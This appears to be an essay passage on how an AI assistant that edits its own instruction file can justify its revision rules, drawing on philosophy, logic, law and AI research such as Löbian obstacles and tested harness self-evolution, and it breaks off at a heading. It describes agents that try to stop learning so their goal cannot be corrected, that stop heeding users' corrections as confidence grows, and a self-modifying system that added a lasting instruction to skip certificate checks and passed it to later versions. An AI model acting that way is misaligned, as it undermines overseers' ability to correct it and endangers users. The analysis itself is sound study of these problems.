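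The philosopher Gary Watson asked in 1975 why second-order desires should have any special authority, since they are only more desires. An agent could consult a third-order desire about the second, but that desire would face the same objection. Frankfurt thought that a person could end the series by committing himself decisively to one of his desires. That would end it, but Huck could commit himself decisively to his shame. Neurath's image suggests a better answer, that a second-order desire is one more plank in the boat. Huck could have asked whether his shame was consistent with everything else he knew about Jim.

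### Uncertainty about what to value

An agent can also be unsure which goal it ought to have. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that accuracy is the right goal and a 40% chance that popularity is. It can score each option by both goals and weight the scores by these chances.

| Option | If accuracy matters | If popularity matters | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim at accuracy | 8 | 5 | 6.8 |
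| Aim at popularity | 4 | 10 | 6.4 |
| Find out first, then aim at whichever matters | 8 | 10 | 8.8 |

For now the assistant should aim at accuracy. If new evidence lowered the chance that accuracy matters to 50%, the first two values would become 6.5 and 7, and it should switch. It would gain most from finding out first, so it has a reason to welcome correction that a realistic agent with a settled goal would lack. (The table assumes that a popular answer is worth as much, if popularity matters, as an accurate answer is if accuracy matters. Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty disagree over whether such comparisons make sense.)

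How designers build in the uncertainty affects whether an agent will resist learning. Everitt and colleagues discuss agents that learn what to value, and warn about designs in which learning replaces the utility function. A realistic agent that now aims at accuracy, and foresees that tomorrow's lesson will make it aim at popularity, expects to give four fewer accurate answers as a result. It will therefore try to become an agent that no longer learns. An agent whose utility function already refers to whatever the evidence turns out to favour has no such motive, because it can aim at popularity tomorrow without changing that function. This second agent is like the magazine whose editors announce in advance that readers should follow someone else from January, though the two agents might behave identically today.

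The assistant also becomes less open to correction as it grows more confident. Once it is 99% sure that accuracy matters, aiming at accuracy has an expected value of 7.97, and first finding out whether accuracy matters has an expected value of 8.02. It will therefore stop asking its users if asking means giving up more than a twentieth of an answer. This is reasonable if it became confident for good reasons, but if it misread the evidence, it will stop listening to its users when their corrections are most needed.

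The assistant's view of what counts as evidence about value stays fixed here. Two assistants might both begin at 60%, but one treats applause as a sign that popularity matters, while the other asks users a month later which answers they were glad to have had. They could see the same users and end up with opposite goals. The list of possible goals also stays fixed. Users may mostly need help thinking for themselves, which is neither accuracy nor popularity. An assistant that has never conceived of that goal gives it no probability, so evidence can only shift its probabilities between the other two.

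## Changing the rule by which changes are judged

In each of these cases the assistant changed its aim by relying on something that stayed fixed, such as a weight, a preference about its own aims, or a view of what counts as evidence. Line 5 of the instruction file has that role. It lets the assistant change a line only if the change serves the other lines better. But nothing in the file exempts line 5 itself from change.

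Suppose the assistant finds that several edits it approved have made its answers worse. A user suggests a stricter line 5: "Change a line only if the change serves the other lines better in a trial on a copy of the file." The assistant decides that this rule would serve lines 1 to 4 better than the present wording, because a trial would expose bad edits before they did harm, and it makes the change.

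Writers on philosophy, logic, law and computer science have found four different reasons to doubt that an agent can properly change the rule by which it judges changes, although most people would call doing so sensible.

### The paradox of revisability

Quine's holism leaves every statement open to revision. Jerrold Katz, an American philosopher of language, argued in 1998 that this makes the holism incoherent. He thought Quine's account depended on three principles: noncontradiction determines when people must revise their beliefs, universal revisability determines where they may do so, and simplicity determines how they should. His argument, which Tamminga and Verhaegh set out in *Katz's Revisability Paradox Dissolved*, runs roughly as follows.

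1. No statement is immune to revision.
2. The three principles are statements, so they are not immune either.
3. Every argument for a revision has the three principles among its premises.
4. An argument for rejecting one of the principles therefore has a conclusion that contradicts one of its own premises, so it cannot be sound.
5. Nobody can rationally reject the principles, so they are immune after all.

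Katz wrote that such an argument "saws off the limb on which the argument rests". He thought dropping a principle without calling it false would be no better, because the argument for dropping it would then lack a premise it needed. The assistant seems to be in the same position, since its reason for adopting the trial rule depends on the old line 5, which it then deletes.

The fourth step is weaker than it looks. Suppose a juror trusts a witness until he admits that he lies whenever he is under oath. She can hold this against him without continuing to trust him. In general, if a principle and some other premises together imply that the principle is false, the other premises alone imply that it is false. Elstein (2007) points out in *A New Revisability Paradox* that this rescues arguments against universal revisability. The same reasoning can't be used to save arguments against noncontradiction,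 because it relies on noncontradiction.

The Australian philosopher Mark Colyvan gave a more general reply in 2006. He argued that someone may be able to defend a principle before a revision but not after it. Once she has made the revision, she has to defend only her rejection of the principle, and her new beliefs support that rejection, if only because it is one of them. Colyvan admitted that this defence is circular, but he thought people might have nothing better to offer for their most basic principles.

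That leaves open what made the revision reasonable. Elstein suggests that the old principles led to trouble by their own standards, that the new ones do not, and that neither set forbids the change. The assistant can say something similar. The old line 5 let through edits that harmed lines 1 to 4, and the trial rule would stop many of them. This defence is reasonable, but a bad revision can meet the same conditions. For example, a sect whose doctrine conflicts with its leader's latest sermon can restore consistency by agreeing that the latest sermon always prevails.

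Elstein thinks Katz's argument fails, but he offers a different paradox. It concerns the belief that experience can sometimes justify a change of belief. If some experience leads a woman to give this up, she comes to believe that no experience could justify a change of belief. Her new view implies that the change she has just made was unjustified, and she could have foreseen this. Elstein concludes that she cannot rationally revise this belief, and that Quine was therefore wrong to say that people can revise all their beliefs. Colyvan had compared giving up universal revisability to voting democratically for a dictatorship, which is unwise but not paradoxical. Elstein replies that his case is like treating the vote as the dictatorship's only source of legitimacy.

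A standard such as "Never change a line" can avoid the paradox by applying only to the future. An assistant that writes "Make no more changes after today" can consistently think that today's change was right, just as a man may have good reasons to stop reading reviews once he has bought a car. A revision rule can therefore abolish revision without contradicting itself. The practical danger is that the assistant would have no approved way to go back.

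Philosophers still disagree about the universal claim that everything is revisable. *The logic of Quinean revisability* (2010) defends formal systems that meet Quine's conditions without contradiction, while *Is Everything Revisable?* distinguishes two readings of the claim and argues that both lead to contradiction. The assistant doesn't have to settle this dispute, because it needs only line 5 to be open to revision, and Katz's argument does not rule that out.

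Tamminga and Verhaegh object to the premise that the three principles are statements within a person's theory of the world. In the AGM model, the set K contains the agent's commitments. Consistency is a condition on K, and entrenchment is an ordering of sentences, so an agent can revise K without including either in K or using it as a premise. On this view, the principles describe how people revise their beliefs. People can also change the principles, but not in the way they change a belief about ravens or planets.

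This is a good answer to Katz, but it brings back the worry that line 5 may only describe how the assistant revises. If so, the assistant could rewrite that line and go on revising as before.

### Rules that an agent cannot learn from a statement

In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a story about this gap between a sentence and a practice. Achilles presents a tortoise with two premises about a triangle and the conclusion that follows from them. The tortoise accepts the premises but not the conclusion. Achilles asks it to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes this in his notebook, but the tortoise still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles adds a fourth premise, that if the first three are true, the conclusion must be true, and so on. By the end he has nearly filled the notebook, and the tortoise still hasn't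 drawn the conclusion.

Quine used the story to argue against the view that logic rests on conventions, since people would need logic to apply the conventions. In 1974 the American logician Saul Kripke turned the argument against Quine, who had suggested that scientists might adopt a new logic for empirical reasons. Kripke imagined a man who never infers anything about a particular case from a universal statement. In the dialogue that Cohnitz and Nicolai quote in *How to adopt a logic*, the man believes that all ravens are black but cannot work out the colour of a raven in a dark room. Kripke tells him that every universal statement implies its instances. The man believes this too, but it is itself a universal statement, so he can't apply it to the one about ravens.

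Romina Padró named this the adoption problem. On her definition, which Devitt and Roberts (2023) quote in *Changing Our Logic*, adoption has two phases. A person accepts a logical principle and then, because of that acceptance, begins to infer in accordance with it. Boghossian and Wright (2024) reconstruct the argument in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*:

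1. To adopt a rule, an agent must accept a statement of it and let that statement guide its inferences.
2. A statement guides an agent only if the agent infers from it what to do in the case at hand.
3. The statement of a rule is general and conditional. It tells the agent what it may do whenever certain conditions hold.
4. To apply the statement, the agent must therefore move from the general to the particular, and from "if" to "then".
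5. An agent that cannot already make these two moves cannot adopt the rules that permit them.

A chess player can follow the rule for castling in this way, by checking that the conditions hold and inferring that she may castle. But Boghossian and Wright doubt that rules always guide people through inference. A tennis player may decide to run to the net after his first serve and stay back after his second, and then do so all afternoon without working out what his plan requires. If people had to infer that a rule permits each inference before making it, they could never make one. Boghossian and Wright also ask why the two abilities must exist beforehand, when hearing the rule might produce them at once.

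They then offer a version of the problem that avoids both objections. Padró's example is a man, Harry, who has some grasp of the word "all". He can look at a tray and report that all the biscuits on it are chocolate, but he does not infer anything about a particular biscuit from such a statement. Any statement of the rule he lacks will contain "all" or some equivalent, which Harry will understand only as he already understands "all". The statement therefore can't teach him the new practice. Reading it might still cause him to start reasoning differently, but he would not have learned the practice from its content.

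The adoption problem applies to fewer rules than it may seem to. Cohnitz and Nicolai imagine someone who does not know that if a particular thing has a property, then something has that property. Once he hears the rule, he can infer from "this sheet of paper is white" that something is white. He needs some basic skills to do this, but not the rule he is learning. They argue that people with such skills can rationally revise their logic. Fiore (2022) also denies, in *What the Adoption Problem Does Not Show*, that the problem makes logic unrevisable.

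Practice can also teach someone a rule that they could not adopt from a statement of it. Cohnitz and Nicolai credit Devitt and Roberts with a reply that separates knowing that a principle holds from knowing how to reason by it. Someone could train Harry to reason by it. *Change of Logic and the Adoption Problem* (2025) argues that he lacks a concept, which he could acquire through an activity that uses it, such as a game of seeking and finding. This seems the best reply to Kripke. On this view, some rules cannot be adopted from text alone, but they can still be taught, and the rest of logic remains open to change.

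### What this means for an instruction file

Language models can already apply general statements to particular cases, so an assistant will rarely resemble the tortoise. But Boghossian and Wright's version of the problem has a close parallel in ordinary instructions.

Suppose the assistant treats a claim as supported whenever a source discusses the same subject. The user adds to line 1, "The source must really support the claim." The assistant reads "support" as it did before and changes nothing. The user would do better to write, "Quote the sentence in the source that states the claim, and leave the claim out if there is none." This works because the assistant can already find and compare sentences. Examples of supported and unsupported claims might help for the same reason. If neither helps, the assistant probably needs more training, which the file cannot provide.

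The trial rule has the same problem, because the assistant still has to interpret "serves the other lines better". An assistant that wrongly thinks confident answers are better supported could run a trial on a copy, find that the copy gave more confident answers, and approve the edit. The trial would give it more evidence, but it would misread that evidence just as it had misread the edits. Adding a line such as "Always follow the lines of this file" would not help, since only an assistant that already followed the file would obey it.

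An instruction can also bring out habits that it doesn't describe. If a model has learned from human writing how careful librarians answer questions, "Answer like a careful librarian" may bring out many of their habits. In Boghossian and Wright's terms, this is closer to triggering a practice than to teaching one. This makes short instructions useful, but an editor can't predict their effects from the wording alone.

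### Ross's puzzle about amendment clauses

Now suppose that the assistant understands the trial rule and will follow it. A puzzle from constitutional law suggests that the old line 5 still could not have authorised it. Section 88 of the Danish constitution prescribes how Danes may amend the constitution. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross raised the question of whether they could use this section to replace it, first in *On Law and Justice* (1958) and then more fully in a 1969 paper, "On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law". Applied to the file, his argument is:

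1. A change to the file is valid if and only if it serves the other lines better (the old line 5).
2. The trial rule serves the other lines better.
3. So the trial rule is valid.
4. According to the trial rule, a change is valid only if it has done better in a trial on a copy.
5. This contradicts the old line 5, from which the trial rule got its validity.

Ross thought that no valid argument could lead from a premise to a conclusion that contradicts it, so an amendment clause could not authorise its own replacement. He also doubted that a clause could meaningfully refer to itself. The puzzle is especially awkward for the file because nobody tested the trial rule on a copy before adopting it, so by its own standard the rule should not be in the file.

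Countries nevertheless use amendment clauses to change those same clauses. In 1953 the Danes used their old clause, which required the approval of 45% of the whole electorate, to adopt a constitution whose own clause requires only 40%. Just under 46% of the electorate voted in favour. Ross didn't think they had broken the law. He inferred that an unwritten norm stood above the written clause. Under this norm, people must obey the authority set up by the amendment clause until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor until it names another, and so on. In his view, no legal procedure could amend this higher norm.

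The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered the earlier version of the argument in "Self-Referring Laws" (1964). He saw nothing wrong with a clause that refers to itself along with many other clauses. For example, the sentence "Every sentence in this book is in English" is meaningful even when it appears in the book. He also saw no conflict between the old and new clauses, because they apply at different times. Officials should use the old procedure until they have replaced it, and the new one after that.

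Hart's reply works well for the file. If the assistant makes the change on Tuesday, the old line 5 governs Tuesday's edit and the trial rule governs later ones, so it no longer matters that nobody tested the trial rule. Ross could fairly say that the word "until" brings in his unwritten norm. The file contains no dates, so the assistant must already understand that an edit takes effect when it is made and leaves earlier edits in force. But this understanding can still be open to amendment. The assistant could add a line that delays every edit by a week, or even make the trial rule apply to past edits, though the rule would then cancel itself. The simplest precaution is to begin the trial rule with "From now on".

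The American philosopher Peter Suber thought the contradiction was real if every valid law must follow logically from earlier ones, but in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990) he rejected that assumption. He argued that a new amendment clause becomes law because officials and citizens accept it as law, and they plainly do accept such changes. Suber had earlier invented Nomic, a game in which each move is a proposal to change the rules, including the rules for changing rules. If a paradox leaves nobody able to settle whether a move is legal, the starting rules award the game to the first player who cannot complete a turn.

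Suber's account explains how the Danes could do what Ross's argument seemed to rule out. It also fits Tamminga and Verhaegh's view that revision principles are part of what people do. But acceptance can make almost any rule valid. If people grow used to a government that took power in a coup, its decrees can become law even though the old constitution prohibited them. Likewise, an assistant could write a new line 5 that the old one forbade and begin to follow it. The new line would then be in force without stepwise approval.

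Hart's answer is therefore more useful to an agent that wants each step approved. Line 5 can permit its own amendment if the amendment meets the line's present wording and applies from then on. This permission does not show that the assistant was right to think the trial rule would do better.

### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that rewrites itself only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. He called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. One part of the program acts in the world, and another searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its code, the available information about its environment, and its utility function.

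The machine searches for a proof that switching to a particular new program now has higher expected utility than keeping the present one and searching further. When it finds such a proof, it switches. It can rewrite any part of itself this way, including the part that searches for proofs. The comparison already includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so Schmidhuber could argue that each switch is the best choice available, given the axioms and the utility function.

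A machine with a false axiom about its users, or a utility function that counts the wrong things, could therefore prove that a harmful rewrite was an improvement. Schmidhuber also accepted that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the machine would have to ignore some good rewrites that it could not prove were good. In most real settings, it could prove something useful about very few rewrites. For example, nobody can derive from axioms how users will react to a new limit on the length of answers.

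A proof-seeking machine will often have reason to leave future decisions to its successor, which will also rely on proofs. This creates a more surprising difficulty, because the machine has to prove that its successor's proofs will lead to good decisions.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent formal theory that contains basic arithmetic, and let □P stand for the statement "T proves P". One would expect a reasoner who uses T to endorse □P → P, which says that if T proves P, then P is true. The German logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that T can almost never do this:

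if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

T can thus prove "If T proves P, then P" only when it can already prove P. The theorem's short proof uses Gödel's method for constructing sentences that refer to their own provability. This method gives a sentence L that is equivalent in T to □L → P, so L amounts to "If T proves this sentence, then P."

1. Suppose that T proves □P → P.
2. If T proves L, then T proves □L → P, since the two are equivalent.
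3. If T proves L, then T also proves □L, because T can check its own proofs.
4. From these two results, if T proves L, then T proves P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P.
5. With the supposition, T proves □L → P. But that is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. T therefore proves □L as well, and hence P.

If P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □P → P means that T does not prove 0 = 1, i.e. that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

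Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the result to self-modification in "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle" (2013). Suppose an agent takes an action only when T proves that the action will achieve the agent's goal. The agent is considering handing over to a successor that will follow the same policy in situations the agent can't foresee.

1. The agent reads the successor's code and proves that the successor will take an action only if T proves that the action achieves the goal.
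2. To approve the successor, the agent must prove that whatever action the successor takes will in fact achieve the goal.
3. It therefore has to move from "T proves that this action achieves the goal" to "this action achieves the goal", for every action the successor might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T permits this move only for actions that T already proves will achieve the goal.
5. The agent would have to check the possible actions one by one beforehand, so it would gain nothing from handing over to a successor that can decide for itself.

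The agent could not approve even an exact copy of itself by this route. The obstacle affects only agents that require proof before acting and need a general proof that their successor's reasoning is sound. A person who trusts her own judgement because it has usually served her well does not face this obstacle, and neither does the assistant when it predicts from experience that the trial rule will help.

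### Partial remedies for the obstacle

An agent can prove that a weaker theory than its own is sound. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on up to T₁₀₀. An agent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₉₈. After a hundred rewrites the agents reach T₀ and can go no further, and each agent is a weaker reasoner than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also discussed more elaborate constructions in which agents can keep approving successors indefinitely, but presented none as a complete solution.

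Another remedy replaces proof with probability. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and several colleagues described a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The method works like a market in which traders buy and sell bets on statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. The method's defining condition is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

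Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that such a reasoner comes to trust its own later beliefs. Let Pₙ(φ) be the probability it gives to a statement φ on day n, and let m be some later day. Roughly, when n is large,

Pₙ(φ, given that Pₘ(φ) is at least p) is at least about p.

If the reasoner learns today that in a month it will give a certain conjecture a probability of at least 90%, it should give the conjecture a probability of about 90% or more now. (The exact theorem slightly blurs this condition, because the reasoner may be unsure whether its later probability will fall just above or just below 90%.) This is consistent with Löb's theorem, because the reasoner expects only that its later confidence will be about as reliable as it appears, not that everything it comes to believe will be true.

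Self-trust alone would not be very impressive, since the woman who expected reversals in her draws trusted her method too. A logical inductor has the further merit that no efficient trader can exploit it without limit. But the result holds only in the long run, with no useful guarantee about any particular day, and the method takes far too much computation for practical use. The result also concerns a reasoner that runs the same procedure for longer, so it does not show that the reasoner should trust a successor with a different procedure, which is what the assistant becomes if it replaces line 5.

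### Testing against a fixed measure

Developers who let language-model agents modify themselves usually rely on tests. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask when a test justifies adopting a change. A harness is everything in an agent except the language model, including its prompts, instruction files, code and tools, and how these work together. In the theory, the model stays the same, and the agent proposes changes to its harness after failing at some tasks.

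The theory's two basic assumptions are that a fixed reward scores each result from 0 to 1, and that the tasks users bring do not depend on which version of the agent they meet. A change is then reliable if it raises the expected score over all users' tasks. It is not enough for the agent to do better on the tasks it used to fail, because it may do worse on the others.

Let Z be the share of attempts that fail at present. Let L be the improvement on failed tasks, counted as a contribution to the overall average. Let δ be the largest average change in score, up or down, that the developers allow on the tasks where the agent used to succeed. Cai and colleagues prove that

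overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ,

so a change is safe to adopt if L is greater than (1 − Z)δ. Suppose the assistant fails 30% of the time, and a new wording of line 2 raises the average score on failed tasks by 0.4. L is then 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12.

| Average change on other tasks, at most | Largest possible loss | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.085 |
| 0.10 | 0.070 | 0.050 |
| 0.20 | 0.140 | None |

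The new wording in the last row might still be an improvement, because some of the changes on other tasks could be for the better. So the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Developers have only estimates of these quantities, so the paper's validation rule, called Two-Gate, allows for error. The estimated improvement on failed tasks must reach a threshold, and the estimated change on other tasks must stay below a limit. The guaranteed gain must also remain positive when every estimate is shifted by its full margin of error in the unfavourable direction. For the middle row of the table, with a threshold of 0.12 and a limit of 0.10, margins of 0.02 reduce the guaranteed gain from 0.05 to about 0.014, and the assistant may adopt the new wording. With margins of 0.03, the gain is slightly negative, and the assistant must reject the same wording.

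Cai and colleagues limit the chance of adopting a change whose real gain is smaller than promised, and they show that the guaranteed gains add up over a series of changes. The risks of error add up too. If the assistant accepts a 5% risk at each of 20 steps, the bound on the total risk is 100%, which guarantees nothing. To limit the total risk to at most 5%, it must limit the risk at each step to 0.25%, which requires more testing.

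### What the test rejects and what it misses

A strict test also rejects many good changes. Cai and colleagues used three methods to generate changes to a program that solves data-science problems in Python, with 96 candidates from each method. Their initial validation, which used 48 tasks in each of four settings, approved only two of the 288. In a separate evaluation, between 26% and 39% of the candidates from each method appeared to meet the target for a worthwhile change, though with wide margins of error. The researchers later retested one candidate that had been rejected for too little evidence, and found strong evidence that it improved the average score on the evaluation tasks by at least 5.5 percentage points.

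The problem gets worse as an agent improves. Two-Gate counts the whole allowed change on other tasks as a possible loss. If an agent fails a tenth of the time and the allowed change is 0.10, the rule cannot approve any further improvement once the average score reaches 0.91, even if the estimates are exact. Cai and colleagues propose another rule that counts only the losses a candidate causes and can approve some changes above that score. But the remaining improvements must get smaller as the score approaches 1, and smaller improvements are harder to tell from harm. In the worst case, halving the remaining gap to 1 at least doubles the minimum number of test runs.

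An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose visa questions make up a tenth of the tasks the assistant used to handle well. A limit of 0.10 on the average change across those tasks would allow the assistant to go from perfect to useless on visas, as long as nothing else changed. Cai and colleagues give a stricter condition that protects every group above a chosen size, but testing it takes more data.

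The assumption about tasks may also fail. Shorter answers could lead to more follow-up questions, or cause people with complicated problems to go elsewhere. The assistant's average might then rise because the users it served badly had left. Developers can use the theory to correct for such effects only if they can estimate the size of the effects before adopting the change.

A new line 5 presents a further problem, because it may not affect any answer today. The assistant would then score the same under either wording, so the trial rule would fail the test even if it might be useful later. Conversely, Cai and colleagues construct an example in which an agent makes a successful first change and then can no longer generate any change that would meet the target. A test of the next version's answers would not reveal this.

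To compare two revision rules, we have to see what agents do with them. Pu and colleagues recommend paired continuations, in which two copies start from the same point with equal budgets for further changes but use different update mechanisms. The assistant could let one copy edit itself under the old line 5 for a month and another under the trial rule, then score both on the same new tasks. This would be slow, and a month might not be long enough, but it would test the trial rule on what it is supposed to improve.

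All of this requires a measure that the agent cannot alter. Otherwise it could raise its score by changing what counts as a good answer, as the hedonistic agent does. But a measure that the agent cannot alter may still be a bad one. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave a self-modifying system tasks involving self-signed security certificates. The system added a lasting instruction to skip the check that a website's certificate is genuine. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean set of tasks.

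Somebody who noticed this would want a new measure that penalised insecure code. No number of trials scored by the old measure could show that the new one was better. The people in charge would have to judge the new measure by their other standards, such as their concern for users' security, much as the assistant judged a change to line 2 by the rest of its file.

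## Where a long series of small edits can lead

Cai and colleagues could add up the gains from a series of changes because they scored every change with the same fixed reward. An agent that judges each edit by its current standards has no fixed measure of this kind. Its tenth version approves the eleventh by standards that the first version may not share, so ten approvals in a row may lead to a result that the first version would reject.

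### Direct overlap and chains of overlap

In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asked what makes someone the same person at two different times. John Locke had suggested that it was memory, but people forget much of what they do. Parfit therefore distinguished direct connections between earlier and later versions of a person from chains of such connections. A woman may remember nothing of a certain day twenty years ago, but if on every day since then she has remembered something of the day before, a chain of memories connects her to it. Parfit also counted other direct connections, such as an intention that someone later carries out, or a belief or desire that lasts.

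Parfit called such direct connections psychological connectedness, which comes in degrees. Connectedness is strong if there are at least half as many connections as nearly every actual person has from one day to the next. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman may be strongly connected to her self of yesterday, and that self to the self of the day before, and so on back through twenty years, without being strongly connected to her self of twenty years ago. But she is continuous with that earlier self. Identity also has to carry over from link to link, so a criterion of identity can appeal to continuity but not to strong connectedness. Parfit nevertheless thought connectedness was the more important relation, "both in theory and in practice".

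Continuity of values is the same kind of relation between sets of standards. Suppose an assistant starts with a file of ten standards, version 1, and replaces one of the original ten each month.

| Versions | Standards in common |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 9 |
| 1 and 6 | 5 |
| 6 and 11 | 5 |
| 1 and 11 | 0 |

If sharing half the standards counts as strong connectedness, version 1 is strongly connected to version 6, and version 6 to version 11, but versions 1 and 11 share none. The change is slower if the assistant picks a line at random each month, because it will sometimes replace a line that is already new. After ten edits, it has an average of 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5, of its original standards left, and the average falls below one after 22 edits.

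Small edits therefore preserve continuity of values, but this is true almost by definition and guarantees very little. An unbroken history may be enough to make a repaired ship the same ship, as Parfit thinks. But someone who wrote the first file to ensure accurate answers will want to know whether version 11 gives them, and an unbroken history does not settle that. Counting lines does not settle it either, because it gives a rule about accuracy the same weight as a rule about commas.

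### Gandhi and the pills

A user could make all of these changes without consulting the assistant. Requiring each version to approve the next may not lead to a better result. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander (2012) describes a case where this fails. Somebody offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he knows people would die and doesn't want that. Somebody then offers him a million dollars to take a pill that reduces his reluctance to kill by 1%. A man with 99% of Gandhi's reluctance is very unlikely to hurt anyone, and the money could save lives, so Gandhi accepts.

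The offer is then repeated. The original Gandhi might decide that he could safely take five pills but no more. But the Gandhi who decides whether to take the sixth has only 95% of the original's pacifism and minds a little less about losing more. If every Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5% more murderous than he already is, he will keep taking pills until he is killing everyone in sight.

Suppose Gandhi earns d million dollars for taking d pills and would pay d²/10 million dollars to avoid the damage they do. The pills are then worth a net d − d²/10 million dollars to him.

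| Pills | Worth to the original Gandhi ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 100 | −900 |

The original Gandhi would like to stop at five pills. But if each later Gandhi repeats the calculation from his own starting point, he counts the next pill as his first. It is therefore always worth $0.9 million to him, and Gandhi ends up taking all hundred. Every Gandhi in the series has approved the next, even though the first would have paid $900 million to prevent the result.

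Each version of an agent can approve the next even if the first rejects the last, because approval, like strong connectedness, need not be transitive.

### When approvals add up

The example works only because the pills change the standard by which Gandhi judges pills. If they weakened his eyesight instead, he would judge the sixth pill by the same standard as the first and stop when the total damage became too great. Alexander thinks that real slippery slopes resemble the example when changing the rules also changes people's opinions about how the rules should change. He suggests that the Catholic Church may keep a traditional practice because it fears that people who saw it drop one would lose respect for tradition and want it to drop more.

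The damage also has to grow faster than the number of pills. If every pill did half a million dollars' worth of damage, the original Gandhi would value the whole series at $50 million and approve of the result. And his tolerance must not shrink too quickly. If he moves as far as he is willing to each time, but then tolerates only half as much further change, he loses at most 10 points in total (5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + …), however often he repeats this.

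Finally, each Gandhi considers the next pill without considering what he will do after taking it. If the original Gandhi foresaw the whole series, he would see that he was choosing between no pills, worth nothing to him, and a hundred, worth −$900 million, and he would refuse the first pill. The example is therefore consistent with the theorem about realistic agents. Those agents judge a successor by everything it will go on to do, including the changes it will make to itself, so if each approves of the next, the original agent approves of the whole series. But few agents can predict their distant successors, and an assistant that edits its own file cannot. Refusing the first pill also means turning down what is almost a free million dollars, which Alexander finds odd.

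A series of small steps can also end badly even if nobody's values change. Alexander imagines a country where 49% of the people are atheists who hate religion, and 51 small religions have 1% each. A Zoroastrian who dislikes Taoists, Sikhs and Jains lets the government ban all three. Without these allies, the remaining believers are outnumbered by the atheists 49 to 48, and the atheists can ban Zoroastrianism too.

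Standards can protect each other in the same way. Suppose the file has one line about mentioning contrary evidence and another about admitting uncertainty. Either would count against the proposal "Always sound confident". If the assistant deletes the first because it makes answers long and the second because users find it tiresome, there may be no line left that counts against the proposal, even though each deletion may have looked reasonable by itself. To judge each deletion properly, the assistant needed to consider which future edits the line was preventing, and line 5 does not require this.

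### The order of the edits

The result can also depend on the order in which proposals arrive. Suppose the assistant receives two proposals for new lines, and applies line 5 to additions as well as changes:

- A: "Include every warning that the source gives."
- B: "Leave out anything the user did not ask for."

Proposal A serves line 1, because an answer without the warnings may claim more than the source supports. Proposal B serves line 2, because it keeps answers short. Either would pass if it came first, but the other would then fail, because users seldom ask for warnings and so adding the second proposal would harm the first. Two copies of the assistant could therefore follow the same rule faithfully and end up with opposite policies on warnings if they considered the two proposals in different orders.

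Gandhi's case is similar. Alexander suggests that Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if Gandhi took more than five pills. If Gandhi arranges this at the start, he stops at 95%. If he thinks of it only after five pills, he will prefer to set the limit at 90%.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) reports some evidence that the order in which people read cases affects their general standards as well as their judgments about the cases. Their follow-up, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), explains how this might happen. People who read about pushing a man off a footbridge before they read about flipping the switch were more likely to judge the two acts alike. Someone who judges them alike has less reason to accept the doctrine of double effect, according to which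 it is worse to cause a death as a means of saving others than as a side effect.

Among philosophers, order affected endorsement of this doctrine and of a principle about moral luck, but not of a principle about acts and omissions. Among other academics, it affected endorsement only of the principle about acts and omissions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman call the evidence tentative, and answers to a single questionnaire can't show whether such effects last.

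According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls accepted that "the course of reflection itself" might affect which principles a person settles on, and that she might have several equilibria open to her. This is a bigger problem for anyone who thinks that the endpoint of reflection determines what is valuable. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines the view that people should value whatever an idealised version of them would value, perhaps one with full information. He points out that the idealised person would have to learn things in some order. If she reads a certain novel before having a certain experience, she may end up with very different values than if she had the experience first, even if she eventually gets to everything.

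One could define the right process as the one a person would endorse after going through it. Carlsmith replies that this test is too easy to pass. Someone who could brainwash a man into caring only about paperclips could probably also get him to regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

A commenter on the essay proposed a way around this. People could take "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next" instead of accepting any process that endorses itself. Carlsmith thought this was a reasonable version to defer to. It is stepwise approval, though, and Gandhi's pills show that it can go badly wrong. The commenter expected it to help with the first few steps, while there are obvious and urgent things to fix, and to be of little use after that. He also warned that even early steps can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires, much as they can change the balance of power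 within a group.

Carlsmith considers two other responses. The routes may all lead to much the same place, or, if they do not, the endpoints may still agree on some things. He doubts, for example, that many of his possible idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could. The assistant could therefore give a set of proposals to several copies of itself in different orders, and adopt only the edits that all the copies end up with. In the example about warnings, this would rule out both A and B, and the assistant could leave the choice to its user. It could not try every order, since ten proposals can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, but a sample would show which edits depend on the order.

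### Learning or corruption

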